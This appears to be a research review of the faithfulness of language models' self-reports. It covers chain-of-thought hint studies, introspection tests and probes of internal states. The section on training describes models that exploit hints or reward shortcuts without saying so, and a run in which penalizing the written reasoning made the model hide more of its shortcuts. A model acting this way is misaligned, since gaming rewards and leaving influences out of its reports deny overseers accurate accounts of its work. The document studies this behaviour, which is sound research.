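Young asked each question only once without a hint, so the study doesn't directly measure how often answers change by chance, but a sixth hint gives a rough estimate. It moved the target answer to position A and added no text. Each prompt contained only one question, so the models had no pattern to notice, but 186 answers still changed to the target. If chance produced that many changes for every type of hint, it would account for 9 percent of all the changed answers in the table, but 29 percent of those that followed the hint about an earlier conversation. Excluding the chance changes would raise the acknowledgment rate for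 that hint from 36 percent to at most 50, and the overall rate from 70 to at most 77. Chance could therefore explain part of the difference between hints, but not most of the missing acknowledgments.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on whether the hint is helpful. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 95 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A helpful hint points to an answer the model might have reached alone, so leaving it out of the explanation is not always a mistake. A harmful hint conflicts with the rest of the reasoning, which gives the model something to comment on.

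### What a missing mention means

An explanation that omits the hint may still be accurate in what it includes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the usual test confuses incomplete explanations with ones that misdescribe the reasoning. They ran hint experiments on three small models and, like earlier researchers, found that the explanations for at least 80 percent of the changed answers did not acknowledge the hint. They then examined those cases in other ways.

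One check was to replace the whole chain of thought with three dots and see whether the answer changed. If it did, the text had contributed to the answer even though it omitted the hint. The answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many of the experiments, and in up to 60 percent for one model. Suppose a hint favors option B, and the model then writes arguments for B that lead it to choose B. The arguments are a real cause of the answer, but the reader can't see what prompted them. Similarly, Daniel might write that he ordered pizza because the fridge was empty, when he only looked in the fridge because an advertisement had made him hungry.

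Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 explanations for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of several would acknowledge the hint. Gemma 3 4B, one of the models, acknowledged the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts about 90 percent of the time. They take this as a sign of incompleteness, since the model evidently could mention the hint. But a user normally reads only one explanation, and if each has a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, 16 of them will include at least one mention about 90 percent of the time. Extra attempts hardly raised the chance of an acknowledgment for hints in data tags or visual marks.

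### The chain of thought as a diary

A model writes its chain of thought during the task and in order, so it has much less to reconstruct than the Oxford diarists, most of whom wrote their entries afterwards. Young's results show how much a later summary can lose. They come from a keyword search for the hint in both the reasoning and the final answer.

| Model | Hint mentioned in reasoning (%) | Hint mentioned in final answer (%) |
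|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 98 | 5 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 98 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93 | 0 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 60 | 30 |

Young interprets the gap as suppression. A simpler explanation for some of it is that the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply leaves little room to mention what influenced the choice. The effect is the same either way for anyone who sees only the final answer.

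A chain of thought can also be more trustworthy than a diary, because writing it can be part of doing the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes research finding that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. On an easier question, a model may settle on an answer early and keep writing long afterwards, which the paper describes as "performative" reasoning. A long calculation is therefore better evidence of how a model reached its answer than a paragraph supporting an answer it could have given at once.

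Some of a model's reasoning may also happen outside its written chain of thought. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called "recurrent depth" to do this. Even an accurate chain of thought would then cover less of the reasoning, like a time-use diary with some hours missing.

Researchers can plant a cause in a model's written reasoning, which is the counterpart of the diary in a time-use survey. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted sentences into models' reasoning that told them to leave out something a good answer would normally include. In one version, the reason for leaving out Einstein was hatred of humans. In a milder version, it was that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. As the title indicates, the inserted reasoning affected the models'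 answers, but the models did not disclose it. A model's later account of its reasoning can therefore be wrong even when that reasoning is written down.

### Training that changes the diary

Ordinary training can make what a model writes differ from what it does, even if nobody penalizes particular statements. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints, 75 percent of which were correct. Because following the hints usually worked, the model increasingly followed them, including the wrong ones, but it rarely mentioned them. Four changes to the training method made it mention them substantially more often. Young reports a similar result from Chen and colleagues, whose models learned to exploit hints during training but acknowledged doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

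A penalty on the reasoning can widen this gap. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google that accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work otherwise. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

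According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts appeared 61 percent less often in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more common. Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, from 100 to 126.

| Shortcuts | Start of training | End of training |
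|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this assumption, the model took only about 10 percent fewer shortcuts openly, while the number it took without mentioning them quadrupled. A count of suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the model's behavior was getting worse.

In a comparable run, Google kept the penalty from affecting the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty, rather than training in general, caused the decline. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Dragan and Popa give it as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. An employer who read workers' diaries and fined them for every break would have the same problem, because workers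 could avoid the fines by not recording their breaks.

Zaman and Srivastava warn that developers might end up training models to mention hints instead of describing what determined their answers. A model that had learned to list every suggestion in the prompt would score well on these tests even if most of the suggestions hadn't affected its answer.

### Preferences planted by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, can plant a lasting habit, whereas a hint affects a single answer. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of risky decisions that never described the decisions as risky. When they asked such a model how it was predisposed to choose between two lotteries, it answered that it was risk-seeking, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

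Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report much more detailed preferences. They invented choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for an apartment. They gave each character five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each feature, such as ceiling height or floor area. To score an option, they put each feature on a common scale, multiplied it by its weight and added up the results.

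Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area. On a scale from 0 to 1, apartment A scores 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.7 for floor area, and apartment B scores 0.5 and 0.2. A's weighted total is 72 − 28 = 44 and B's is 40 − 8 = 32, so Macbeth chooses A.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 such choices for each character without ever showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used those choices to calculate the weights the models were actually using. They asked the models to state those weights in separate conversations, so the models could not look back at their choices. Because the weights were random, the models also could not guess them from common sense.

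| Correlation between stated and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| *Planted preferences* | | |
| Stated by the original model, before fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Stated by the fine-tuned model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| *Preferences nobody planted* | | |
| Before training on correct reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| After training on correct reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

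The original model corresponds to Nisbett and Wilson's observers. Its training covered what people generally want from an apartment but not Macbeth's choices, and its guesses were almost useless. The fine-tuned models' reports therefore contained information that an outsider with ordinary background knowledge lacked. The training on correct reports used other characters, so the improvement did not come just from memorizing the answers.

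People can also do better than Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest. Plunkett and colleagues cite studies that compared the weights people stated with the weights their choices revealed. The correlations vary, and the highest is about 0.80.

### Did the report come from the preference?

A model can accurately report a planted preference without examining it. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that the intervention that plants a trait might also plant a description of it. Training on risky choices could make a model take risks and, separately, make it more likely to call itself risk-seeking. They call this *causal bypassing*, because the training would affect the report without acting through the trait. Betley and colleagues had raised the same possibility about their own results, and Plunkett and colleagues say that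 they did not test for introspection.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for evidence inside the model. They trained Qwen3-32B on choices like Macbeth's and tested it at several points in training. Early on, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the planted preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included a report. Smaller Qwen models learned to make the choices about as well but did not become able to report the preferences, and in two of them the reports tended to be the opposite of the truth.

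So learning to act on a preference doesn't automatically teach a model to describe it. The delay is not universal. In the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, report accuracy either improved alongside the choices or stayed low, depending on the training settings. Qwen's early failure was also much smaller in a single run that let the model reason in writing before answering, so it may have had the information but been unable to put it into words immediately.

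Atkinson and colleagues then compared 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair made the same kinds of choices equally well, but only one gave accurate reports. The researchers estimated which parts of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The two patterns were more alike in the accurate models, with an average similarity of 0.34 compared with 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical. In the accurate models, both tasks also relied most on the same layer, or stage of processing. In the inaccurate models, choosing relied most on a layer 11 layers after the one that mattered most for reporting, so the preference may have been stored too late in the network for the report to use it.

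An experiment on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model supports this explanation. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, which forced the model to store the preferences in those early layers, its reports were much more accurate than when they trained all 40.

If training had planted the choices and the descriptions separately, there would be no obvious reason for them to share so much. Still, the internal measure can't establish whether an individual report is accurate. The scores of the accurate and inaccurate models overlapped, and when Atkinson and colleagues compared 100 characters within one model, similarity correlated at only 0.20 with the accuracy of the reports.

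### From planted causes to ordinary ones

Plunkett and colleagues told the models which five features to weigh. This tests whether a model *can* report an influence that someone names, while a hint experiment tests whether it reports one without being asked. In people, the two can give quite different results. Few students in the detergent experiment mentioned the word pairs on their own, but a third accepted their influence when asked. In ordinary use, perhaps nobody knows which influence to ask about.

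The planted preferences were also unusually simple. Each was a weighted sum of five known features, and the models were trained on dozens of examples of each one. When a model refuses a request or recommends a medical treatment, many learned tendencies may act together, and there may be no short list of weights for it to report.

The models reported their unplanted preferences, which are closer to the ordinary case, with moderate accuracy. But unlike the planted weights, these weights were not random. If a model chooses an apartment by common sense and then describes its choice by common sense, the two will agree even if the description draws on nothing specific to that model. Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers can test for this by having other models guess the weights. Blandfort and Pawar made a similar comparison for general tendencies and found that models had almost no advantage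 in describing themselves.

A model's failure to report a planted cause is more informative about its everyday explanations than a success. A hint is a plain sentence in the prompt, so a model that leaves it out can hardly be relied on to mention a subtler influence. Young also cites Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that chains of thought are often unfaithful in natural settings, without a planted hint.

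A developer who suspects an ordinary cause can sometimes test it as if it were planted. If a model praises a business plan and explains that the figures are sound, the developer may suspect that it was influenced by a sentence in which the user says they wrote the plan. The developer can run the request many times with and without that sentence and compare the answers. This works for anything in the prompt, but not for a habit that came from training, because removing the cause would mean retraining the model without it.

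## Reports of internal states checked with probes

No camera or log records how cheerful a model's internal state is, so researchers can only check its rating of that state against another imperfect measure. The CAPTURE-24 researchers had a milder form of this problem because participants had explained their pictures to an interviewer, which meant the diary and the camera record could share mistakes. A wrist motion sensor provided a third record that did not depend on anyone's memory.

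### A motion sensor as a third record

The sensor measured movement but could not identify activities, so to compare it with the diary and camera records, the researchers gave each activity in those records an energy score from a published list. Sitting quietly scores about 1, and vigorous exercise more than 6. They had all three records for 124 people, covering nearly 17,000 ten-minute slots.

The camera's energy scores correlated with movement at 0.52, and the diary's at 0.50. Adding the camera scores to the diary scores improved the prediction of movement only slightly, so the two records largely explained the same variation. The similar correlations alone would not show this, because each record could have explained a different part of the variation. If the two sets of scores had been unrelated to each other, together they would have explained 0.52² + 0.50², or 52 percent, of the variation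 in movement, about twice as much as either explained alone.

The sensor helps to rule out some mistakes shared by the diary and the camera record. Suppose a man covers the camera lens for half an hour and falls asleep in a chair, but writes in his diary and tells the interviewer that he was gardening. The diary and the camera record would agree, but the sensor would show that he hardly moved. If this happened often, the sensor data would correlate less with both.

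Movement also depends on things like age, weight and fitness, so correlations of about 0.5 do not mean that the records are half wrong. But the sensor can support the other records only where activities differ in movement. It can't settle the largest disagreement between them, because eating, reading and watching television all involve sitting still.

### Building and checking a probe

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, built probes for four states: wellbeing (sad or happy), interest (bored or interested), focus (distracted or focused) and impulsivity (planning or impulsive). While a model processes text, its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. A probe for happiness turns that list into a single score:

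1. Ask the model 20 neutral questions, such as what photosynthesis is, once with instructions to be happy and once with instructions to be sad.
2. Average the numbers over the happy answers and over the sad ones, and subtract the second average from the first.
3. To score a new response, multiply its numbers by these differences and add up the results.

Suppose the list has only two numbers. They average 3 and 1 in the happy answers and 1 and 2 in the sad ones, so the differences are 2 and −1. A new response with the numbers 2 and 1 scores (2 × 2) + (−1 × 1) = 3. The average happy answer scores 5 and the average sad one scores 0, so the new response is slightly closer to the happy average. Real lists have thousands of numbers, and Martorell and Bianchi also adjust for how much each one varies.

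They checked the probes in two ways that did not involve the models' ratings. First, they pushed a model's activity toward a state while it wrote one response and away from that state while it wrote another, then asked a second language model which response better expressed the state. The second model chose correctly 63 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the model and state tested, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Second, they told the models to respond in, for example, the happiest way possible, deleted the instruction and scored the response with the probes. The scores were higher than for the opposite instruction in all 32 combinations of model and state, and the difference was statistically significant in 31.

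The outside judge had a role like the wrist sensor's, because it was given only the text, not the model's internal activity. But both tests concern tone, and a probe built from instructions to act happy may measure how happy the text sounds rather than any state behind it. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge this and take no position on whether models have experiences. They argue that a rating that doesn't even follow the tone of the model's last response is a poor measure of its state.

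### Ratings before and after the question

The study used eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user, on topics such as planning a cheap move or coping with a rejected job application. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and added a question to the copy, such as "could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?" The original conversation continued without the question, so no rating could affect a later turn.

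Ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose on average over the ten turns, while the probe readings for the same states fell. Within each turn, the ratings were only weakly related to the probe readings taken before the question.

| Source of the probe reading | Variation in ratings explained where the link was positive and significant (%) | Variation explained across all 32 combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|
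| The response before the question | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| The start of the answer to the question | 13.6 | 8.4 |
| The start of the reply to the user's real next message | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The first column of figures includes only the combinations where the researchers found a link (13 before the question and 19 after it), so it makes the link look stronger than it is. The second column is not selected this way and shows the same pattern.

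An unreliable probe would also lower the noise ceiling. For comparison, the probe's reading at the very start of a response typically correlated with its average over that response at 0.32 to 0.45, depending on the state. That is roughly 10 to 20 percent of the variation, so 1 or 2 percent is low even by this standard.

The readings after the question have a different weakness. They come just before the model produces its rating, so the probe may partly pick up that rating.

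### What the question changed

Asking for a rating moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the reading after the user's real next message. Asking how long the last response was, which mentions no internal state, moved it by the same amount.

This is reactivity, but it did not depend on naming what the researchers wanted to measure, as any effect of the directive instructions in the exercise experiment would have. A closer human comparison is a beeper that breaks someone's concentration on a book, regardless of what the researcher then asks.

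A new message alone also can't explain the shift, because the comparison reading already follows one. The format of the question may explain it. Every question asked for only a single digit, and the instructions for sounding bored included keeping responses minimal. The probe for interest might therefore register any one-digit answer as boredom. Its readings did fall the most, by 5.3 standard deviations on average. The study did not test this explanation by asking for a single digit about an unrelated fact, such as the number of legs on a spider.

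The content of a question may also matter. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos*, Anthropic's emotion probes gave happier readings for its model Mythos 5 when a question began by introducing the interviewer as part of the company's model welfare team. Another friendly opening might have had the same effect.

The question also removed most of the differences between conversations, so the shift was more than a bias. Readings at the start of two consecutive replies had a median correlation of 0.50. When one of the readings came after a rating question instead, the correlation was 0.12, or 0.15 if the question was about length.

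The model could still have given an accurate rating by looking back at the conversation, just as a person interrupted while reading can remember being absorbed. Martorell and Bianchi found little sign of this. When they asked the model how it had felt while writing its last response, its rating was only slightly more strongly linked to the earlier probe reading.

In one model, Llama 3B, they also pushed the internal activity toward or away from a state at different points. Pushing it only during the last response moved the probe reading there by at least nine times its normal standard deviation but hardly changed the rating. Pushing it from the question onward had most or all of the effect of pushing it throughout. Llama's ratings therefore depended mainly on its state after the question.

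### Inserting a concept

Researchers have a much better criterion when they create the state themselves, as they do with planted preferences. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted concepts into models' activity. To insert "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activity just before it answered a request to talk about bread, subtracted its average activity for other words, and added the difference back during a different conversation. In that conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might insert a thought and asked whether it detected one.

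At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the inserted concept in about 20 percent of trials. In 100 trials with no inserted concept, none of the released Claude models reported detecting one.

Suppose a model with this record faces 100 trials with an insertion and 100 without, and says yes only when it detects an insertion. All 20 of its yes answers are right, but 80 of its 180 no answers, or 44 percent, are wrong. A yes is therefore strong evidence of an insertion, but a no is very weak evidence against one.

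The insertions did not make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions that it normally answered no, so a general bias toward yes does not explain the results. Nor did the model simply notice the concept in its own writing, because Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the detection before mentioning the concept. Lindsey warns, however, that models may invent further details. For example, the experiment could not confirm one model's description of an inserted thought as "overly intense".

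A second experiment tested whether models can use their earlier activity. Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", in a model's response and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the concept of bread into the model's activity before that word, the model was more likely to say the word was intentional, and it made up a reason for choosing it. The model's answers therefore drew on its earlier activity, which Llama 3B's ratings hardly did. The invented reason resembles the explanations that Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave for their choice of stockings.

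A model that says yes when asked whether a concept was inserted into its internal activity may have noticed only that something is unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this by adding trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was inserted into its internal activity. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could often distinguish an insertion from an ordinary trial, but they also reported insertions in many of the obsession trials. When Singh and colleagues added a third answer for manipulation through the prompt, the models still could not tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. They conclude that this test can't show that models introspect, but leave open whether models can.

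### A signal behind a "no"

Later studies suggest that models detect insertions more often than they report them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced detection in Gemma3-27B to two groups of internal features. One group responds to insertions. The other promotes the answer "no" by default, and the first group must suppress it before the model says "yes".

The researchers suspected that training models to refuse requests also teaches them to deny having thoughts. When they removed the part of the model's activity associated with refusals, the share of insertions the model detected rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent. False alarms rose much less, from zero to 7.3 percent, so the change did more than make the model answer yes every time.

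The default "no" also seems to keep models from reporting insertions that did not happen. Before this later training, Gemma reported an insertion about as often when there was none as when there was one. A developer who removed the default entirely might get more correct reports of insertions but would have less reason to trust each report.

Noticing an insertion and naming it also rely on largely separate parts of the model. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that large open models could detect that something had changed without reliably knowing what. The models tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

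In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during only the first exchange of a conversation, and removed it before asking about it. With a plain question, the model's probability of answering yes was 0.3 percent after an insertion and 0.2 percent without one, so its answers gave almost no sign that it had detected anything. But when the researchers read the model's likely answer at each layer, a strong signal for "yes" appeared in later layers and faded in the last two or three.

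The model's answer sometimes reflected the internal signal if the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier activity. The probability of answering yes then rose to 39.9 percent when researchers had inserted a concept, but only to 0.8 percent when they had not. In a multiple-choice version, the internal readout also contained information about which of nine concepts they had inserted, although it never identified cats or bread.

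These results depended heavily on the wording and the model. The same document reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75 to 38 percent. In some conditions, an insertion also changed Qwen's answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Lederman and Mahowald object that finding a concept inside the model shows that the concept is still present, not that the model has recognized it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. A readout can therefore show that a model's "no" leaves out information the model carries, but not that the model recognized the insertion and denied it.

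### Noticing a state and rating it

A model could pass Lindsey's concept insertion test and still give poor ratings of its internal states. The test requires a model to notice a change, but a rating from 0 to 9 requires it to judge a level. People can similarly notice that a room has become warmer without being able to say that it is now 23 degrees. An insertion is also a large artificial change, while a rating in an ordinary conversation has to reflect small natural differences.

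*Don't Ask* gives some evidence that models can use a state without rating it accurately. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed a model's activity toward a state throughout a conversation, its rating of that state rose in 25 of the 32 combinations. Across the models, ratings differed between pushing toward and away from a state by an average of about two points for happiness and one for each of the other states. Some of this effect may come from disturbing the model in general. In the two small models also tested with 20 random directions, the probe's direction had a larger effect than every random direction in only four of eight tests.

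The ratings also distinguished poorly between states. Martorell and Bianchi compared each rating with all four probes. The rating had its strongest link with its own probe in nine of the 32 combinations, compared with about eight expected by chance. A more sensitive test did find that, overall, ratings had slightly stronger links with their own probes than with the others. In Llama 8B, the happiness rating was a better measure of interest than of happiness, with a link of 0.77 to the interest probe and only 0.10 to the happiness probe.

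A model's ratings of itself also rose and fell with its ratings of the user, almost as much as with its ratings of "the assistant", so the self-ratings may reflect the general mood of the conversation. The larger models distinguished themselves from the user somewhat better, but their ratings did not follow the earlier state more closely or match the right probe more often. The study did not test models above 27 billion parameters or let any model reason before answering, so the most capable systems might do better.

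Training might help too. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) taught a 7-billion-parameter model to name inserted concepts, including some that were not in its training examples. This training improves detection and naming, but nobody has shown that it also makes ratings more accurate.

In its welfare assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model's self-rated sentiment in automated interviews is in line with that of other recent models. Similar ratings could mean that the models are in similar states, or that they have learned similar answers. To help tell these apart, a developer could take a probe reading before asking for each rating, then test whether the ratings track the readings across conversations.

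Even a close match between a model's happiness rating and the probe's score would not show that the model had introspected. Singh and colleagues reexamined an earlier experiment in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own internal activity. A simple classifier given only the input text predicted the labels at least as well. A happiness rating could likewise be based on the text of the conversation, so the developer would also need to check how well an outside model can predict the probe's score from that text.
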